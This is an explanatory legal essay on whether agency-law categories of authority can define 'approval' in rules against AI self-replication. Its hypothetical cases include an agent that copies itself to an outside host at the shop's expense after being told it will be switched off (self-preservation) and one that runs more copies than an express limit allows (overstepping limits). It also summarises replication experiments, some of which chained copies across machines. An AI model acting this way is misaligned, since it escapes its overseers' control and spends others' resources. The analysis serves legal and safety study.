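# Agency law's categories of authority applied to AI systems that copy themselves

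## AI self-copying and the rules that require human approval

AI self-copying, also called self-replication, occurs when an AI system sets up another running version of itself, on the same computer or a different one. An approval rule is any law or proposal that forbids an AI system to do this without human approval or authorization. Scientists and policy organizations have proposed such rules. The rules depend heavily on the meaning of "authorization", which the people who write them rarely define. If the staff of a business tell an AI system to start two copies, they have plainly approved two copies. It is less clear whether staff who only asked it to keep a website running have approved an extra copy that it starts when the site is busy. They may also approve the copy later if they find it and do nothing.

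Courts have faced much the same problem with people under agency law, which covers one person acting for another, as a broker acts for a client or an employee for an employer. Much of this law concerns permission. Judges ask whether the person acting had authority for the act, only appeared to have it, received approval afterwards, or had no authority at all. Nobody designed these categories for software, but they are a natural place to look when a rule about AI leaves "approval" undefined.

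### What the proposals require

An early approval rule, which later proposals refer back to, comes from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. The dialogues bring together scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the research organization FAR.AI, names Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The participants agreed on "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross.

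Under the first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

That rule is demanding, at least on paper. The approval has to be "explicit", which seems to leave little room for approval by silence, though it is uncertain how strictly a court would read the word. A human also has to give "assistance", which is help with the work rather than permission, so a person who approves the copying but leaves all of it to the software may have met only half of the requirement. The scientists defined neither term and did not say whose approval counts. It could be that of the company that built the system, the business that uses it, the owner of the computer where the copy will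 run, or a government office. They also did not specify whether a human must approve each copy separately or may approve a series in advance.

The Beijing rule's phrase about ability creates a further difficulty. Read literally, it limits what a system can do, so a system that could copy itself without help would break the rule before making a single copy. FAR.AI's announcement describes it this way, as a ban on developing systems that can replicate autonomously. The statement also makes developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not break the rule. On a narrower reading, each copy is a separate event, and someone has to find out whether a human approved it. Agency law is useful only on the narrower reading, because its categories apply to particular acts.

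Later wording fits the narrower reading better. In an article on AI red lines, the World Economic Forum (2025) gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behavior to prohibit, alongside breaking into computer systems, and noted that the International Dialogues had explored a similar concept. This wording concerns what a system does. It drops the words "explicit" and "assistance" and uses "unauthorized," a common legal term.

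The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter, is looser still. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but does not commit to a particular list. An encyclopedia article about the letter, *Global call for AI red lines*, lists a ban on autonomous replication among several possible bans that the letter's signatories suggest. Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, a summary of the campaign for general readers, describes the limit as no self-replication "without explicit human authorization". That paraphrase restores "explicit" but still omits "assistance". It is unclear whether these differences are deliberate, but they would matter a great deal in a statute.

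AI companies have given self-copying less weight in their safety policies over time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded that trigger in 2024 and dropped it in 2026. OpenAI also moved the capability to a category that no longer holds up a model's release. Governments that want human approval for copying probably cannot rely on these policies to provide or define it.

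### What counts as a copy

Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research divide what an agent must transfer to copy itself into three parts. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model. The harness is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools, and the prompts are the instructions the model works from. Because some of these parts can be copied without the others, people who talk about an AI system copying itself may mean quite different things.

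The simplest form of self-copying is starting another running instance. A company that hosts a model typically serves many users at once from weights that stay on its own servers, so starting a second instance of an agent means opening another session with the same model and similar instructions. Starting a helper agent is similar, except that the helper receives only part of the job and may run on a different, cheaper model. Engineers often call such helpers "subagents", a word that has an older and more specific meaning in agency law.

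Safety researchers usually worry instead about an agent moving its weights to another machine and starting up there. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication strictly. The system must create a separate running copy that has the same functionality as the original and survives if the original stops. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. They explained that an agent built on a model such as OpenAI's o1, which outsiders could reach only through the company's servers, could not make a truly separate copy, because the original and the copy would both stop if OpenAI shut down the server. By this standard, starting a second instance of a hosted model is not self-replication.

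Finally, an agent can install a different model and leave it to carry on the task. The Claude and GPT models did this in the Palisade tests. They had no access to their own weights, so they set up Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Air and colleagues counted a working installation as a successful replication. Pan and colleagues would not have, because they regard installing another open model as a lesser task than reproducing the whole system. The Beijing statement might cover such an installation, depending on whether the new model has "similar or greater abilities", but it includes no test of similarity.

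These disagreements over what counts as copying affect how much the meaning of "approval" matters. A narrow definition of copying leaves most everyday uses of AI agents outside the rule, so nobody needs to ask who approved them. The rule covers much more ordinary activity if copying is defined broadly, and its effect then depends almost entirely on what counts as approval.

### Running many instances as ordinary work

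A broad rule would reach a lot of ordinary activity, as an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2026 shows. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. All of them ran an early version of the same model, with one agent as the lead and the other 999 as helpers. Two months earlier, dozens of agents directed by a researcher had needed 11 days to produce the first version of the proof.

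Anthropic's staff chose the size of the team and assigned the roles, but no researcher steered the mathematics. They put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access. An automatic filter checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed what the agents did.

People set up these 1,000 agents, so this was not self-copying in the strict sense. But it would have been if the staff had simply told the lead agent to start as many helpers as it needed. An AI agent would then have decided how many instances to run, though the result could have looked identical from the outside. Anthropic's documentation suggests that such arrangements are ordinary. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for customers, lists subagents alongside everyday topics such as progress updates and final reports.

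Approvals are on the same list, and the guide distinguishes two ways of giving them. A user can approve steps one at a time while the agent works, or the business that deploys the agent can write approval rules into its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before starting a task. A user who approves individual steps may look at a request to start a particular copy, whereas a business that writes rules in advance decides about a whole class of actions, possibly without thinking of copies.

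Operators can also turn approval off. Palisade's researchers ran their agents with software that either skipped the usual approval of each command or granted it automatically, which was reasonable for an experiment. If a business chose the same setting to save time, anyone enforcing an approval rule would have to decide whether its staff had approved every command or none.

### What tests of instructed copying have found

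Approval rules would be mostly theoretical if AI systems could not copy themselves, and until recently leading developers reported that their systems could do only some of the steps. Pan and colleagues disputed this in March 2025. They told 32 AI systems to replicate themselves, gave each one ten attempts, and found that 11 succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The models dated from 2024 and January 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

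The tests by Air and colleagues, published in May 2026, were harder because the agents first had to break into the machine that would hold the copy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working replica in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. A Qwen model small enough to run on a single data-center chip also reached 33%, and it was copying its own weights.

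In a separate trial, the researchers gave one agent a single instruction and did not intervene again. The agent copied itself to a second machine, that copy made another on a third, and the copy on the third made one on a fourth. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. They had deliberately made the target machines easy to enter, with no layers of defense, so the success rates probably overstate how well the same agents would do against a well-protected company.

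In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across cheap devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable Chinese model, and models stronger than it completed the entire process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach the same level by the end of 2026.

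*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials, but the test was substantially simplified, and the devices lacked a security check that would normally stand in the way. The Anthropic researchers therefore call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

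These tests measure what systems can do when someone tells them to copy themselves, though in other tests some agents have done so without being told. The instructed tests are good evidence that models a small business can rent or download are able to copy themselves, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. They also show how little humans can be involved even when a human starts the process. Palisade's researchers wanted the fourth machine to end up with a copy, and the agent that put it there was working from their original prompt. But no person had dealt with that agent, which did not exist when the researchers wrote the prompt.

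### Principals, legal agents and third parties

Suppose the owner of a lighting shop hires a manager and asks her to keep the shelves full. The manager orders 200 bulbs from a wholesaler. The owner has never spoken to the wholesaler and may not know about the order, but the shop has to pay for it. The reason lies in agency law, which assigns a role to each person involved.

The owner is the principal, the person or organization for whom an agent acts. The manager is the legal agent, a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control. The wholesaler is a third party, anyone outside that relationship with whom the agent deals. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text for law students, lists the elements of the principal-agent relationship: both must consent to it, the principal must have the right to control what the agent does, and the agent must act on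 the principal's behalf.

There is serious doubt about whether software can be a legal agent at all, and the software industry's use of the word "agent" does not make an AI system one. Putting an AI agent in the manager's place can still show what the categories of authority would imply.

The usual source for those categories in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Much of it turns on what it calls manifestations, the words or conduct by which a principal shows what it wants or what it has allowed. In the case of the shop, the main categories work as follows:

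- The manager has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from the owner's manifestations to her, that the owner wants her to place the order.
- Her actual authority is express if the owner gave it in so many words, such as "order 200 bulbs".
- It is implied if the owner never mentioned the order but it is necessary or incidental to her job, or if custom or past dealings show that he would want it.
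- She has apparent authority if the wholesaler reasonably believes, from the owner's own manifestations, that she may order for the shop, even if the owner has privately told her not to.
- Ratification occurs if she had no authority but the owner later approves the order, in which case the law treats it as authorized from the start.
- The order is unauthorized if none of this applies, although other rules may still make the owner pay for harm that she causes.

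Actual authority depends on what the manager could reasonably believe, apparent authority on what the wholesaler could reasonably believe, and ratification on what the owner did afterwards. An order can therefore bind the shop even if the manager had no actual authority to place it. Using these categories to interpret an approval rule requires deciding whose point of view matters, and the proposals give no guidance on this.

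### Six cases

Suppose the shop also sells online, and its staff have told an AI agent to keep the website running. The shop is in the position of the principal, and cloud hosts, the companies that rent out computing power, are third parties. Six variations on these facts cover most of the difficult questions.

- Case 1: The staff tell the agent to start two copies of itself, and it does.
- Case 2: The staff do not mention copies. When traffic to the website rises, the agent starts three in the shop's own cloud account.
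- Case 3: The staff tell the agent never to run more than two copies. It runs four.
- Case 4: The staff tell the agent that they are going to switch it off. It copies itself to an outside host and pays with the shop's details.
- Case 5: A week later, the staff find the copies from Case 3 and leave them running.
- Case 6: One of the copies from Case 1 starts a copy of its own.

Case 1 is probably easy under a rule against "unauthorized" copying. It is a little harder under the Beijing wording, because the staff gave an instruction and the agent did the rest, which may or may not count as human assistance. In Case 2, the instruction sets a goal but doesn't specify the means. The copies stay inside an account that the shop already controls, but they add to its bill. Case 3 has a clear prohibition. Case 5 has the same prohibition, followed by a week of copying, a discovery and a decision to do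 nothing. Most approval rules don't address whether approval can come after the copy.

Case 4 involves an outsider who will want to be paid. The outcome also depends on what kind of copy the agent made. If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the agent could have moved the weights. If the shop rents a hosted model, the agent could have moved only its harness and prompts, and the developer could still cut the copy off by refusing to serve it. The agent could also have installed a different model on the new host, as the Claude and GPT agents did in Palisade's tests.

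In Case 6, the staff asked for two copies and now have three. They never told the first agent whether its copies could make more. The copy that started the third one may have received the original's instructions, including the one to start two copies.

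## Whether software can be an agent in law

The six cases put an AI agent in the place of the lighting shop's manager. The obvious objection from lawyers is that the manager is a person and the software is not. If they are right, the agent in Case 3 never had any authority, so it makes little sense to ask whether it went beyond that authority when it ran four copies. The objection has a strong basis in current law, but it does not rule out every use of the categories.

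### The objection, premise by premise

Section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which one person must put another's interests first. Under the definition, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, the relationship begins when one person "manifests assent to another person" that the other will act on the first person's behalf and under that person's control. The other person must also consent. A comment to section 1.04 excludes computer programs as both principals and agents, and adds, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Instrumentalities are tools, and the law attributes what a tool does to the person using it, regardless of what the tool had permission to do.

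Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's sole Reporter (its lead drafter), reached the same conclusion about today's AI agents in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. Mik (2026), reviewing the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, quotes her description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In DeMott's view, it is the legal agent of neither, even if it can work for long periods without supervision.

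The argument that software cannot be an agent in law depends mainly on the premise that agency requires two persons. Mik points out that legal personality comes from a decision by lawmakers, and that software does not acquire it by becoming complex enough. Lawmakers and courts have granted it to things that are not human. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), lists corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment. All of these have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace, whereas an AI agent can act by itself but has no legal status. Rajagopalan argues that granting it personhood would be neither necessary nor sufficient to govern it.

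Agency also requires consent. An AI agent can produce the words "I'll do it" or refuse, as GPT-5.4 often did in Palisade's tests, a little like a manager accepting or declining a job. However, a model's refusals largely reflect how its developer trained it, and the shop can switch the software on without its agreement. A court would probably not recognize any of this as one person consenting to work for another.

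A legal agent also owes duties, above all loyalty, and can be sued for breaking them. The shop has no such claim against its software, although it may have one against the company that supplied it. According to Mik, DeMott adds that legal agents must have assets of their own because they are liable for losses they cause to their principals and to third parties. This is probably the weakest premise as a matter of definition, since a manager with no savings is still a legal agent. It matters more in practice, because a cloud host with an unpaid bill gains nothing from a rule that makes software liable if the software has no assets.

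Control is the requirement of agency that an AI agent comes closest to meeting. The shop's staff can give it instructions and shut it down, but they may not be the only people directing it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses system prompts the customer never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers who share their revenue. Agency law presumes a more direct grant of authority from principal to agent.

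If the premises hold, a tool can malfunction or do more than its user wanted, but it cannot exceed its authority, because authority is something one person gives to another.

### Replies to the objection

Kolt writes that the apparent consensus is that AI agents cannot be legal agents, but he finds the Restatement's support for this view thin. The Restatement's comment cites a single article and omits earlier scholarship that pointed the other way. Its words "at present" also suggest that better technology could change the rule. Among the writers Kolt cites, John Fischer argued in 1997 that the law should treat a computer as it treats a human agent whenever a principal uses the two in the same way. Matthew Scherer observed in 2018 that agency law already accounts for agents having discretion and sometimes acting against their instructions.

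These are good reasons to think the rules would be useful for AI agents, but they don't show that the rules already apply. The law requires an agent to be a person, and neither writer's point establishes that software is one.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in a 2011 book on autonomous artificial agents, and Lauren Henry Scholz, in a 2017 article, suggested that courts could regard AI systems as "constructive agents". Lawyers use "constructive" for a deliberate fiction. For example, a person who could easily have discovered a fact may have constructive knowledge of it, even if they never learned it. A constructive agent would be something that courts treat as an agent for certain purposes although it lacks the usual qualifications. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes the related argument that attributing an AI system's acts to people through agency achieves what proposals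 for AI personhood are meant to achieve, without granting the system personhood or moral standing.

If software is treated as an agent by legal fiction, it is difficult to decide which rules of agency law should apply to it. DeMott warns that picking and choosing from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology from the doctrinal specifics that anchor its meaning". One of those specifics is imputed knowledge, the rule that a principal has notice of any fact its agent knows that is material to the agent's duties. In Case 3, the rule could mean that the shop "knew" about the extra copies from the moment they started, a week before any member of staff found them. DeMott thinks the rule could simplify litigation over opaque systems. Mik is more cautious, because the rule was developed for human knowledge and the information in a model's weights is difficult to extract. A court that applied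 the categories of authority to software but not this rule would have to explain why.

Other scholars avoid the problem by claiming less. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and expressly does not examine whether it applies to AI agents. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. Agency law directs attention to what the user left out, such as whether the agent may use any website, when it must check with the user, and whether it can pass work to other agents. Staff who tell an agent to keep a website running leave out much the same things. The objection doesn't affect this use of agency law, but a court could not decide a case with it. Kolt also doubts that the law's usual remedies would work for AI agents, since it is unclear how anyone could impose a financial penalty on one.

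Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, found that computer science and law are both concerned with under-specified instructions, but that technical ideas of an agent only partly match the legal one. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, rejected applying agency law directly. They treat it as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look to engineering for ways to do both. Much of their answer relies on APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another. In Case 3, the shop could set up its cloud account to reject any request for a third copy. A human manager can always disobey an order, but an agent confined to that account would get an error message. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents with the duty of loyalty in mind, because they find it missing from current computer science. These measures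 could prevent many unapproved copies, but they give a judge little help with a copy that already exists.

Kolt suggests that the two camps might be reconciled if agency is a matter of degree, an idea he traces to Chopra and White. The more autonomous an AI agent is, the stronger the case for applying agency law to it. This fits the intuition that a spreadsheet has no authority to exceed, while a system that runs a shop's website for weeks might have something like authority.

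Some legal scholars argue that agency law is a poor fit for software. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that if the law gave software actual authority, the resulting relationship would be "unrecognizable" as one between principal and agent. Shawn Bayern argued in 2021 that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to algorithms that behave unexpectedly, and introduces new ambiguities that it is poorly equipped to resolve. Simon Chesterman argued the same year that software's autonomy is a reason against applying agency law. A principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so the user could escape liability just when the software is hardest to control. Agency law also presumes that the agent itself bears some responsibility, which software cannot do.

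Chesterman's point about who should pay is serious, but it has less force against an approval rule, which depends on whether a human approved the copy. A court could find that nobody approved a copy and still make the shop pay for the damage the copy did.

### How the law attributes automated acts without agency

Courts dealt with automated decisions long before anyone sold AI agents, without asking what a machine had authority to do. In a well-known American case, Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, had stopped paying his car insurance premiums, and his cover ended in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a premium check to the local agent of his insurer, State Farm, and told him what had happened. The agent forwarded the check to the regional office but did not mention the accident or when he had received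 the payment. State Farm's computer then automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, about 45 minutes before the accident.

State Farm argued that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover, because the reinstatement of the policy was the unavoidable product of an unimaginative computer. A federal appeals court disagreed. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, Murrah (1972) wrote for the court that a computer follows only the information and directions people give it, and that it is "man's fault" if the computer does not think like a man.

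The judges treated the computer's act as the company's own. Kansas law required knowledge before a company could waive a right, and the judges found that knowledge in a claims adjuster and a superintendent, who had known about the accident by October 6, four days before the company mailed the notice. The court therefore didn't need to decide what the computer knew or whether it had permission to reinstate a policy. The reasoning fits modern systems less well, because the court could trace the mistake to particular facts that an employee had failed to supply. If an AI agent decides to start three copies of itself, there may be no missing instruction or programming error to find.

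The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws recommended to every US state, sets general rules for "electronic agents", which are programs or other automated means that people use to start or respond to transactions without human review. The name is misleading, since the drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human was aware of what they did. The intention that contract law usually requires comes from the way people programmed and used the machine. In one of the drafters' examples, a computer places an order when inventory data fall within set limits, and the order counts as the act of the person whose computer it is.

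The drafters thought programs could conceivably come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" during the useful life of the Act, and they noted that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. They did not say what the new interpretation should be.

The United Nations commission on international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national statutes. The law expressly covers systems that do not always respond to the same input in the same way. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. UNCITRAL's guide for lawmakers lists factors that may help to identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from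 the action. The person doesn't have to know what the system did at each step.

A separate article, which countries may leave out, prevents the other party to a contract from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

The American statute covers only transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and the Model Law covers only the making and performance of contracts. Neither was written to decide whether a business may run another copy of an AI system. But UNCITRAL's guide suggests that the underlying principles may be useful elsewhere, and the Model Law leaves in force other rules on the operation of automated systems, which could include an approval rule.

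### What the instrumentality view says of Cases 2 and 4

On the instrumentality view, the shop started the three copies in Case 2 by using a tool. This resembles the drafters' example of the computer that reorders stock, except that nobody set a limit or even thought about copies. The shop will probably have to pay the larger cloud bill.

The instrumentality view identifies who must answer for the copies, but it offers no test for whether anyone approved them. Attribution and approval are better treated as separate matters. If the shop approved every copy that counts as its own act, then every copy a user's software makes would be approved, including the four in Case 3, and a rule requiring human approval would never prohibit anything. UNCITRAL's guide supports the distinction, explaining that attribution identifies the person behind an action and is not concerned with that person's state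 of mind. The three copies in Case 2 may therefore be attributed to the shop even if no one there approved them.

Case 4, where the agent copied itself to an outside host at the shop's expense, is harder to reconcile with the view. The host is likely to say that the shop's system placed the order and the shop should pay. Under the Model Law, that claim would not fail merely because the order was unexpected. The optional protection would help the shop only if the host had reason to know that something was wrong, and an ordinary-looking order with valid payment details might give it no such reason. The shop could reasonably reply that it was not using the agent "for that purpose" and that it neither controlled the transaction nor gained from it, and a court could rule for either side.

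If a human manager had done the same thing, the shop could argue that she had no authority. If the host had no good reason to believe otherwise, the host might then have to recover its money from her. With software, the host has no manager to sue, so treating an AI agent as a tool can be harder on the shop than treating it as a legal agent. Many lawyers prefer to treat it as a tool for the same reason.

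Both the Restatement and DeMott define the instrumentality by reference to someone who uses or deploys it. The shop deployed the original, but nobody there deployed the outside copy, and the staff may be unable to stop it once it is running on someone else's machine. It is therefore unclear whose tool the copy is. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposed framework for liability when AI agents cause harm, would at least separate such cases. It distinguishes pure tool use, which it leaves to ordinary product law, from collaborative planning between user and system and from "autonomous drift". Case 4 seems closest to drift. Case 2 is harder to place because the agent chose the means but was still pursuing the goal the staff had set.

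### Three ways to use the categories

The objection defeats some uses of agency law but not others, so its force depends on how a court or legislature uses the categories of authority. The categories could govern the AI agent directly or serve as an analogy, or a statute could adopt them as its test for approval.

For now, at least in the United States, agency law does not apply directly to software. A judge who follows the Restatement cannot hold that the shop's software had implied authority to start three copies, because the software is not a legal agent and had no authority of any kind. Agency law does still apply directly to the people involved. If a junior employee tells the AI agent to start two copies, a court may have to decide whether that employee had authority to approve them for the shop, which is an ordinary dispute about a human agent. UNCITRAL's guide likewise explains that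 the attribution rule does not displace the law of agency, since the person using an automated system may well be using it on behalf of someone else.

Courts can still apply agency law to software by analogy, with some care. A judge interpreting a ban on "unauthorized" copying could ask whether the copy would have been authorized if a human manager had made it under the same instructions. This question does not require the software to consent or own anything. DeMott's warning applies here, and the judge would need a reason for each rule borrowed. The analogy is likely to work best for rules that depend on what the principal said and did, because the shop's instructions are real whether a person or software receives them. It is weaker for rules that depend on what the agent believed.

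The objection is weakest against a statute that adopts the categories, because a legislature can do so without deciding what software is. It could provide that a copy is approved if a human agent with the same instructions would have had actual authority to make it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a loose precedent, since its drafters used the word "agent" for something they considered a tool and attached their own rules to it. A legislature could also adopt only some of agency law's rules, and it would avoid the confusion that worries DeMott if it listed them. For example, it might accept implied authority and exclude imputed knowledge and approval after the fact.

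Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favors updating agency law over time to better account for AI, which could eventually also let courts apply the categories of authority to AI systems directly. The proposals to restrict self-copying do not update agency law, so if a legislature enacted one of them as it stands, a court could use the categories only by analogy.

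## Actual authority, express and implied

A judge comparing the AI agent with a human manager given the same instructions would probably start with actual authority, because it depends only on what the shop told the agent and how the agent could reasonably interpret it.

### What the Restatement requires

Section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency bases actual authority on what the agent reasonably believes, when she acts, from the principal's manifestations to her. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces, that authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives".

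The manifestation has to come from the principal and reach the agent. If the shop's owner hopes that nobody will add to the cloud bill but never shows it through words or conduct, that hope doesn't limit anyone's authority. A stranger can't supply the manifestation either. In prompt injection, for example, attackers hide instructions in web pages for AI agents to read, but a hidden line telling the agent to copy itself is not evidence of what the shop wants.

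The agent must also believe that the principal wants the act done, and this element is the hardest to apply to software. A manager who orders goods despite thinking the owner would object has no actual authority, even if most people in her position would have seen no problem.

The agent's belief must also be reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning controls. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context and the agent's duty to put the principal's interests first. Suppose the shop's staff use "copy" to mean a backup file, and the AI agent has seen messages that make this clear. An instruction to "make two copies before the update" would not authorize it to start two more agents, even if a stranger might naturally read it that way.

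Finally, the court judges authority as of the moment the agent acts. If the staff withdraw an instruction at noon and tell the agent, the copies it started at eleven are still authorized, but any it starts at one are not. How useful a copy turns out to be doesn't affect whether it was authorized.

### Express authority in Cases 1 and 3

In Case 1, the agent started two copies because the staff told it to. It had express authority, so both copies are authorized. The instruction also covers the small steps it requires, such as reserving memory on a server, but it does not settle everything about the copies. Staff who ask for two copies to help with a weekend sale would probably not expect them to still be running three months later. An agent that gave its copies access to the shop's bank account, which the original never had, would be doing more than the staff asked. The instruction also does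 not settle whether the copies may make copies of their own.

In Case 3, the staff told the agent never to run more than two copies, and it ran four. However busy the website was, the agent could not reasonably have believed that the staff wanted four, because an express limit overrides anything the agent might infer from the general goal of keeping the website running. At least two of the four copies therefore had no actual authority, although the shop may still have to pay for harm they cause.

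The agent's authority to start the other two copies is less clear. An order never to run more than two copies suggests that the staff would accept up to two if there was a good reason for them, although it does not instruct the agent to start any. If the agent started the copies one at a time, a court could find that it had authority for the first two only. If it started all four with a single command, there is no obvious way to identify which two were within the limit, and the court might treat the whole command as unauthorized. An approval rule that imposed a penalty for each copy would have to address this problem.

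### Instructions from several sources

A human manager usually takes instructions from one or two people. An AI agent may receive them from the developer that built it, the shop's system prompt and an employee who types a request. Permission settings determine which commands it can run without asking. Because section 2.02 requires reading a principal's words in context, a court would probably read the latest message together with everything else the shop had communicated.

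Suppose the shop's system prompt requires the agent to ask before starting a copy, and an employee later types, "Do whatever it takes to keep the site up tonight." A reasonable manager would not normally think that a general request canceled a specific rule. She might if the employee had the power to change the rule and made clear that he meant to, for example by adding "including extra copies." A court would therefore need to know who wrote each instruction and what the agent had been told about that person's position.

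The developer's instructions have a different effect because the shop is the principal. A hidden developer prompt that encourages the agent to start copies freely is evidence of what the developer wants. It would help to show the shop's approval only if the shop knew about the prompt and accepted it. A developer's ban on copying does not withdraw permission that the shop has given, but the copying may break the shop's contract with the developer, and an approval rule could also require the developer's consent.

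Settings that approve every command automatically are also the shop's conduct, so they are a manifestation of some kind. They most naturally mean that the staff don't want to be interrupted while the agent does its job, which doesn't expand the job itself. If the lighting shop's owner tells his manager to stop asking him to sign each order, she can buy bulbs without his signature but still has no authority to buy furniture.

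### Why access is weak evidence of permission

An AI agent that can log in to the shop's cloud account may be able to start a hundred copies of itself, but this access is weak evidence that the shop wants it to. Businesses often give software broader access than its task requires, because narrow permissions take time to set up. Access alone does not give the agent authority to copy itself, just as a cashier's key to the stockroom gives no authority to take the stock home.

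*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorization to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper proposes its own registration system to fill this gap, but the distinction holds whether or not that system would work.

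Access can still be useful evidence if someone granted it for a purpose. If the staff created a special account for starting copies of the agent and gave the agent the password, a reasonable manager in the agent's position would infer that they expected her to use it. A quota is more ambiguous. According to Geopolitechs' commentary *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, many Chinese experts believe that limits on computing power and credit can keep agents under control. A quota of ten copies would stop an eleventh, but it would not show that the shop wanted ten, especially if the cloud host had set the number by default.

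Refusing access is usually better evidence of what the staff want than granting it. If the staff have blocked the command for starting copies and the agent gets around the block, it is hard to argue that the agent reasonably believed they wanted the copies.

### Implied authority and the courier

Because no one can list every step of a task in advance, an agent has implied authority to take the unlisted steps the task requires. In Open Casebook's examples, a driver hired to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, because the journey requires it. A mechanic told to repair a car's brakes may use a half-inch socket without specific instructions, but is not authorized to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology.

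Riedl and Desai use the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier, which leaves the choice to the agent. Suppose the principal also sets a $100 spending limit and a 10 a.m. delivery deadline, and UPS charges $95 while the US Postal Service charges $75. Riedl and Desai think the agent could reasonably choose UPS, given recent problems with the mail, because the price is within the limit. If the agent exceeds its authority by spending $150, it has to pay the $50 difference itself.

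The example shows that an agent with implied authority need not make the cheapest choice or the one the principal would have made, as long as the choice is a reasonable way to carry out the instruction. It also shows how a limit ends the agent's discretion, as in Case 3. The remedy does not carry over to software, which has no money to pay the $50. An extra copy may also have acted on customers' orders before anyone notices it.

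Riedl and Desai compare implied authority to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values even when their instructions are incomplete. Such training makes models better at inferring what a user left out, but Riedl and Desai warn that circumstances can still make the right choice hard to see. An agent told to buy groceries may have implied authority to get them at the best price, but during a bird flu outbreak the agent has to choose between paying a very high price for eggs and coming back without any. An AI agent faces much the same difficulty when a website gets busy and computing power is expensive.

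Custom and past dealings can also support implied authority. Engineers commonly set up websites to add computing capacity automatically when traffic rises, so a manager in that business could expect her employer to accept some extra capacity. It is less clear that letting AI agents add copies of themselves is customary yet, although developers already offer helper agents as an ordinary feature. Past dealings would be stronger evidence. If the agent started three copies during the last two sales, and the staff saw the bill and paid it without complaint, a reasonable manager in its position would probably think she could do it again. But section 2.02 refers to circumstances of which the agent has notice, so past dealings may count for little if the agent keeps no record of earlier sessions.

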